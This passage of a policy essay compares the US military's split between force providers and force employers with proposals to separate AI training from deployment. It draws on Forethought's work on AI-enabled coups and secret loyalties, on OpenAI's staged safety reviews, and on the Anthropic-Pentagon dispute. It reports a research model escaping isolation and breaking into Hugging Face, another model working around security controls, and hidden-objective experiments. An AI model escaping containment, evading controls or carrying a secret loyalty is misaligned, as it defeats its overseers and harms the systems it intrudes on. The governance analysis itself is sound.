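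General Christopher LaNeve, who had been Hegseth's senior military assistant, took over as acting chief, so the Army continued to have a working chief of staff. He had already become the Army's vice chief when the department cut short General James Mingus's term. ABC News' *Trump nominates LaNeve as top Army officer* (2026) reports that Trump did not nominate LaNeve as permanent chief until November 17, more than seven months after George left.

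George pressed for an official inquiry into an unauthorized Army helicopter flight near the home of the musician Kid Rock, and Hegseth blocked the inquiry, according to a Guardian report cited in Inquisitr's *Trump nominates Gen. Christopher LaNeve as Army chief of staff* (2026). The reported dispute suggests what a more independent chief might have done. The flight took place days before George's removal, but the timing does not prove that the dispute caused his removal.

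The effect on the people who remain may matter more than any single removal. Representative Austin Scott, a Georgia Republican, predicted a "chilling effect" on the military and asked LaNeve at a hearing why George had gone. LaNeve told him to ask Hegseth (Timotija, 2026, *Georgia Republican says ouster of Gen. George will have 'chilling effect'*). If Scott is right, officers will now raise fewer objections, and the department will need fewer dismissals to get its way. Outsiders might then mistake the lack of visible conflict for contentment.

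Talmadge found that armies tend to fight worse when rulers promote officers for personal loyalty, which is another reason for concern. The comparison with Iraq has limits, since LaNeve has served in the Army for 36 years and US forces still train hard and work together. But Hegseth also plans to cut a fifth of all generals and admirals by the start of 2027, so he will make many more decisions about whom to keep.

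### Checks outside both chains

The illustration also shows the value of a check that a President cannot replace. Suppose he can still replace two of the three officials up to twice each, but the third consent must come from a body he does not control. If that body also refuses with probability 0.3, the order's chance of passing falls from 0.92 to about 0.66.

Congress's control of money comes closest to such a check. In June 1973 Congress voted to cut off funds for bombing Cambodia, and Nixon vetoed the bill. He then accepted a compromise that ended funding for US combat in Indochina on August 15, and the bombing stopped. In 1993, after 18 Americans died in a battle in Mogadishu, Congress barred the military from spending money on most operations in Somalia after a set date the following March.

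In both cases Congress acted after the fighting had started. A President can begin an operation with forces and fuel that Congress has already paid for, and may finish it before the next budget. Congress also needs two-thirds of each house to override a veto, and few members want to be accused of abandoning troops in the field. The executive branch can sometimes find other money. During the October 2025 government shutdown, it paid service members partly from unspent research funds.

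The Senate's power to confirm affects who holds an office, but not what that person orders. LaNeve's nomination may test that power, though rejecting him would not reinstate George. The Senate usually confirms service chiefs easily, but officials told The New York Times that LaNeve may not have enough votes, according to Inquisitr.

Acting appointments weaken this check further. Trump named an acting Army Secretary three days after Dan Driscoll resigned (Weaver, 2026, *Adam Telle named acting Army secretary following Driscoll’s departure*). Force employers sometimes have acting leaders too. Holsey's deputy was leading Southern Command when US forces deposed Venezuela's president in January 2026.

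The Senate can also use confirmations as leverage over policy, with mixed results. Shane (2023), in *Senators could force confirmation vote on Navy, Air Force leaders*, reported that posts on the Joint Chiefs were vacant and hundreds of promotions were waiting. Senator Tommy Tuberville had held them up to protest the Defense Department's policy of paying travel costs for service members who sought abortions. Vice chiefs and other acting leaders did the work of the vacant posts. Tuberville gave up most of the blockade that December, and the department kept the policy.

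Courts have restrained presidents more at home than abroad. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped Truman from seizing steel mills to keep up production for the Korean War. In December 2025 it refused to let Trump deploy National Guard troops in the Chicago area while a lawsuit continued. Judges have usually avoided deciding whether a foreign war is legal. When an Army captain argued in 2016 that Congress had never authorized the war against the Islamic State, a federal judge dismissed his case without settling the question. Lawsuits are also too slow to stop an air strike, which is over in minutes.

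The people who receive the orders are the last check. Service members must obey lawful orders, but they must not commit a crime even if a superior orders them to. In 1971 a court-martial convicted Lieutenant William Calley of murdering Vietnamese civilians at My Lai and rejected his defense that he had followed orders. This duty applies in both the operational and administrative chains, and a President cannot remove it by replacing one commander.

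The duty to refuse unlawful orders works best when the crime is obvious. Military law presumes that an order is lawful unless it is plainly illegal, so an officer who refuses one may go to prison if a military judge later finds that it was lawful. The duty also does not cover orders that are merely unwise. Shinseki could not lawfully have refused to supply troops just because he thought the occupation force was too small.

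Officers often depend on military lawyers to tell them which orders are lawful. In February 2025 Hegseth fired the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, and the Navy's equivalent post was already vacant, according to Cook. He had called military lawyers "roadblocks". A Secretary may have good reason to replace a lawyer who gives poor advice or delays operations without cause, but he then chooses the people who will advise officers on whether they can refuse his orders.

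## Separating AI training from AI deployment on the same pattern

Soldiers, officers and military lawyers can resist a leader because the leader needs their work. A leader with powerful AI might need far fewer people. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, warns that a few insiders at an AI developer, or even one, could shape a powerful model, direct its use and eventually seize control of a country. The paper considers AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons design, hacking and strategy, and argues that heads of state and military officials could misuse it too.

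The paper describes several ways this could happen. Leaders could replace employees or soldiers with AI that obeys only them. Someone at the developer could give a model a secret loyalty, so that it seems to serve its users but works for somebody else. A small group could also keep the most capable models for itself. These dangers reinforce each other. For example, a chief executive who had replaced human researchers with obedient AI could tell it to build secret loyalties into the next model, and no employee would have to know.

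The argument relies mostly on reasoning about future systems, since nobody has attempted such a coup. But the chief executive of an AI developer normally already has authority over both training, which gives a model its abilities and dispositions, and deployment, which means running it on real tasks. Congress made different officers responsible for building military forces and for using them, and an AI developer or a legislature could try to separate training from deployment in a similar way.

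### Providers and employers in an AI company

The force providers of an AI company are its training teams. They choose the data, write down how the model should behave and adjust the model until it mostly behaves that way. The force employers are the people who use the model, including product teams, outside customers and the company's own engineers.

| US military | AI developer |
|---|---|
| Services | Teams that write a model's rules, prepare its data and train it |
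| Combatant commands | Product teams, staff who use the model in their work, and customers |
| Secretary of Defense's decision to send forces | Safety review before a new kind of use |
| Secretary of Defense | Chief executive |
| President | Board of directors |

The analogy is weakest for the company's own researchers, who may train a model one week and use it the next to write code for its successor. It is also weak at the top, because voters choose a President, while a company's directors usually answer to shareholders or, in OpenAI's case, partly to a nonprofit's mission.

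### Separate teams under one chief executive

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, staff train and test the model in an environment without internet access. Employees then use it for real work, and finally the company offers it to the public. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model enters the next stage, according to 日本時事新聞's news report on the document, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release.

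The move from research to staff use most resembles a service handing a unit to a combatant commander. OpenAI regards this move as a large change in risk because it gives the model access to the internet, employees' messages, and the company's source code and internal systems. Before allowing the move, staff test whether the model behaves as its developers intend and whether monitors can follow what it is doing. Monitoring continues afterward.

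OpenAI tightened these rules after a research model escaped its isolated environment during a cybersecurity test in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The reviews therefore mainly guard against models that misbehave and outsiders who misuse them. They could also make it harder for an insider to secretly deploy a tampered model, but only if the reviewers can overrule that insider.

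Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group drawn from the company's leaders recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject its recommendations. The group's role is close to that of the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, who advises but does not command. These rules may change, since OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

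The board's Safety and Security Committee is a stronger check. It can halt a model's release, and its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in a lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the committee had twice formally requested a delay. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, counts this as limited evidence that the committee is doing its job. That assessment carries some weight because the coalition has little reason to flatter OpenAI. The committee also oversees decisions about earlier stages, but its power to halt releases might not help with a model that the chief executive never plans to release, the case that most worries Davidson and his co-authors.

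A board's legal powers can also fail in practice. OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. The employees decided the outcome because the company could not operate without them. They could have used the same power to stop a chief executive, but they would lose it if AI did most of their work.

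In November 2026 OpenAI also let four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, examine its models and safeguards from inside. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes procedures for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. The assessors can publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. They could expose a problem that employees were afraid to report, but they cannot block a deployment.

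Davidson and his co-authors would divide the work more finely than OpenAI's three stages do. They suggest separate teams for writing the rules for a model's behavior, writing the general software that turns rules into training data, producing the data for a particular model, and training that model. A person on only one of these teams would find it much harder to give the model a secret loyalty. They also want several people to review all the code, although they admit two people could conspire. This would divide the work within the provider, which the Goldwater-Nichols Act never did for the services.

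All these teams would still report to one chief executive, who could reorganize them or replace the people in them. The arrangement would therefore protect the company much better from a dishonest engineer than from the chief executive.

### A developer and an independent customer

A customer that buys access to a model has its own leaders, so the developer's chief executive cannot direct both organizations. The dispute between the Defense Department and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, tested how much either could limit the other.

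Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. The company loosened some of its usual terms for national security work but kept bans on using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Secretary Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, according to the court opinion described in *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). Amodei answered on February 26 that the company could not agree "in good conscience" (Toropin and O'Brien, 2026, *Dario Amodei says he ‘cannot in good conscience’ bow to Pentagon’s demands*).

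Unlike a military service, a private company such as Anthropic can usually turn down a contract. The department could look for another supplier, but it went further. On March 3, Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a supply chain risk. Three days later, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two separate legal powers. In August a federal judge in California found one designation to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other 2-1. The majority found that the department had "ample support" for concluding that Claude's continued use was a security risk the law covers. Anthropic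 said it disagreed and was considering further review (Press Rundown, 2026, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*). The September ruling left the restrictions in place for the department's own use of Claude and for contractors' work for the department.

Both sides have serious arguments. In the department's favor, Truman wanted military power to rest with civilians accountable to voters, and Amodei is unelected. A commander also needs to know that a tool will keep working even if its maker comes to dislike the war. In the supplier's favor, laws may take years to address a new technology, and "any lawful use" leaves the department free to do whatever Congress has not yet forbidden. The department also loses little from one supplier's refusal if it can buy elsewhere.

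Anthropic's refusal was a limited check on power because the company could block its own participation but not the policy. The department could replace a supplier that refused, much as a superior can replace an official who refuses. Other developers have now seen how refusing can hurt a company, and some may ask for fewer limits.

The dispute also shows that a provider may know little about what its customer does. On February 28, two days after Amodei's refusal, the United States began its war with Iran, and a missile strike killed an estimated 120 children at an elementary school in Minab. In June Amodei said he did not know what role Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026). He also said the use had not violated Anthropic's policies, because a human makes the final decision.

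Those two statements are consistent only because Anthropic's rule depends on whether a person made the decision, not on how much the model contributed. That may be a weak limit in a fast campaign. With the help of an AI platform that runs Claude, US forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many officers work in parallel and choose some targets long in advance, so the average does not show that anyone rushed the decision about the school. But a supplier that sees neither the questions nor the answers cannot tell whether a person considered a decision carefully or approved it in a hurry.

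Congress had more leverage than the supplier. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a bill that would limit Hegseth's travel funds until he releases the investigation into the strike, according to Amnesty International USA.

### A split that the law requires

A legislature could forbid any one company to both train and run AI models. One company would train a model, and another, with different owners and directors, would run it. Suppose the head of the training company wanted 10,000 copies of the model to work secretly on a successor loyal to him. He would have to ask the operating company for the computers, and its staff would see an enormous job with no clear purpose. If the head of the operating company wanted a more obedient model, he would have to ask the training company to make one.

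No such law governs the leading US developers. OpenAI (2026) published a framework in May explaining how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and a European Union code of practice for general-purpose AI. Both concern how developers manage and disclose risks. The EU's AI Act gives different duties to "providers", which develop AI systems or put them on the market, and "deployers", which use them, but the same company can be both.

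OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October 2026, lists even more roles. The company wants governments to require four groups to secure the systems each controls: developers, services that host models, organizations that offer them to the public, and users. This would make it clearer whom to blame for a break-in, but one company could still fill the first three roles, as OpenAI does.

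Forethought comes closer to proposing a split between training and deployment. It recommends "vertical disintegration", meaning that different companies handle different steps in producing and supplying AI. If a government ever combined the leading AI projects into one, Forethought would want several organizations to sell access to that project's models, and legislators and courts to oversee the project.

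| Arrangement | Who can act alone | Who can block | Who can replace a person or company that refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate teams in one company | The chief executive, unless the board intervenes | The board | The chief executive can replace reviewers and team leaders |
| Developer and independent customer | The developer with its own models; the customer within its contract and the law | Either can refuse a deal, and courts can review some disputes | The customer can change suppliers if rivals are good enough |
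| Split that the law requires | Neither company, for large-scale use | Either company, the regulator or a court | Only each company's own owners and directors |

A legal split would be the hardest of these to undo, because a chief executive could not end it by reorganizing the company. Congress divided the banking industry this way in 1933, when it made banks choose between taking deposits and underwriting most securities. The rule lasted in some form until 1999.

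Even with the law, both companies would have a common superior if a President could pressure them and direct the regulator. The law would offer even less protection in a single government project, where the official in charge of both training and use would be in much the same position as the Secretary of Defense. Davidson and his co-authors think governments should avoid such a project unless they need it to reduce other risks.

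### Where the military comparison fails

A destroyer depends on the Navy for sailors, repairs and spare parts as long as it sails. A finished AI model is a file of numbers, and anyone who has it and enough computers can copy and run it without the developer's help. A customer that holds the file therefore depends on the developer much less than Central Command depends on the Navy. If the developer instead runs the model on its own computers, it can see every request and cut the customer off in seconds, which is more control over daily operations than any military service has had since 1958. Whoever holds the file and the computers has much of the power, regardless of either side's title. If a model were widely copied, its developer would keep some influence only because customers want its next model.

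Soldiers can also refuse orders. If a general orders 10,000 soldiers to fire on a peaceful crowd, some of them will probably object, and their objections may encourage others. Ten thousand copies of one model have the same training, so they will probably give nearly the same answer to the same order. This resembles the extreme case in the earlier calculation, where all the officials agree or all refuse.

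Developers can train a model to refuse unlawful orders, and Davidson and his co-authors want them to. The people who write the model's rules would then decide in advance which orders it resists. They would also have to decide what it should do when the law is unclear and two officials both claim legal authority. Davidson and his co-authors warn against training models to defer completely to a committee, because the committee could then seize power. Training is also imprecise. For example, OpenAI's research model broke into Hugging Face without being told to.

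A force provider's influence is mostly visible. The head of Pacific Command can inspect a ship, question its crew and read the Navy's budget. A secret loyalty in an AI model could be very hard to find, and separating training from deployment could make it harder by keeping the customer from seeing the training records. Forethought cites a 2025 experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues, in which teams looked for an objective that researchers had hidden in a model. Teams that could see the training data found it, but a team that could only question the model did not. Like that team, an independent customer normally can't see the training data.

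The way a model is used also affects how later models are trained. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that it had paused staff use of a new model after the model worked around security controls. It then turned such incidents into tests for later models. Military training also draws on lessons from the field, but an AI developer can build them into a new model within a month or two. A customer whose work supplies many of those lessons gains some influence over what the developer builds.

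Developers are also among the heaviest users of their own models. OpenAI had 10,000 AI agents work together on a single mathematics problem, and 日本時事新聞 reports that the company cites the scale of such research as one reason for strict controls before release. The military equivalent would be the Army sending its newest brigade into action to design, recruit and train the next one. A law that let developers use their models for research would not cover the activity that Davidson and his co-authors fear most, but forbidding that use would stop much of the work of building AI.

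### What separation would cost

Separate organizations fix problems more slowly. If a customer finds that a model gives dangerous instructions, a company that both trains and deploys the model can tell its trainers the same day and retrain it. Two separate companies would have to agree on what happened, who should pay and which records they could share. For a similar reason, Hegseth wants his Autonomous Warfare Command to combine the buying and use of drones.

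Each company would also know less about misuse. After a release, OpenAI looks for patterns across many accounts, since a person preparing a cyberattack may spread the work among several. An independent host would have the account records, while the training company would have the people who best understood how the model might help an attacker. Sharing everything would solve this, but it would reduce users' privacy and could bring the two companies so close that neither acted as a check on the other.

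Checks also cost money. OpenAI's new monitoring used about 20 percent more computing power, according to Constantin. A legal split would add contracts, duplicate staff and inspectors. Large companies could afford these costs more easily than small ones, so the law might leave fewer developers and give each of them more power. Davidson and his co-authors acknowledge that many of the security measures they propose could make a company less productive, and they think leaders will drop the expensive ones first.

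### When separation would add a real check

The most important condition is that no one person can dismiss the leaders of both sides. Within one company, this would mean a safety board that the chief executive did not appoint and could not remove, with its own staff and the ability to address the public directly. Fixed terms would help, but the dismissals of 2025 and 2026 in the US military show that they protect leaders only as far as the law limits early dismissal. A company would therefore have to put these protections in rules that the chief executive could not change alone.

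The rule would also have to cover the developer's internal work. A limit based on computing use would work better than one based on release, because a secret project to build a loyal successor would probably need a lot of computing. Forethought suggests that research projects that use more computing should need approval from more people. Small experiments could go ahead freely, which would keep the burden low.

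The people who run a model, or auditors working for them, should be able to examine its training data and training code. Someone other than the user should see records of how the user employs the model. For classified military work, that reviewer could be a congressional committee with technical staff, since a supplier may have neither the clearance nor the public standing to judge a war. Forethought also recommends taking a digital fingerprint of a model right after training. The customer could compare fingerprints on delivery to confirm that it had received the model the auditors examined.

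OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing certain large training runs. If a review waits until a model is ready for customers, the developer could already have used the model before the review.

Finally, customers need a choice of developers. If only one company can build a good enough model, its refusal leaves customers with no alternative, and a government is likely to respond by taking control of the company. With several suppliers, one refusal would be less disruptive, but also less effective at stopping a bad policy. Having several would also protect better against secret loyalties, provided they did not all build on the same underlying model.

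Some of these measures come from published proposals, while others are inferences from the military case that nobody has tested on AI.

| Measure | Origin |
|---|---|
| Different teams write a model's rules, prepare its data and train it | Forethought |
| Contracts let both the developer and the government veto dangerous uses | Forethought |
| Several organizations sell access to a central project's models | Forethought |
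| Developers document safety before continuing a large training run | OpenAI |
| Developers, hosts, deployers and users each have security duties | OpenAI |
| No company may both train and run the most powerful models | Inference from the military case |
| Safety reviewers serve fixed terms | Inference from the military case |
| Trainers give a written statement of risk before each major new use, as the Navy does for a deployment | Inference from the military case |
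| Either side can stop a model, but restarting it takes both | Inference from the military case |

The last measure, for emergencies, would let either side stop a model but require both to restart it. A model that is breaking into outside systems should not keep running while two companies negotiate, and OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. But stopping a model can also do harm if, for example, a hospital or an air defense battery is relying on it, so for uses like these the customer would need a backup that the developer could not switch off.
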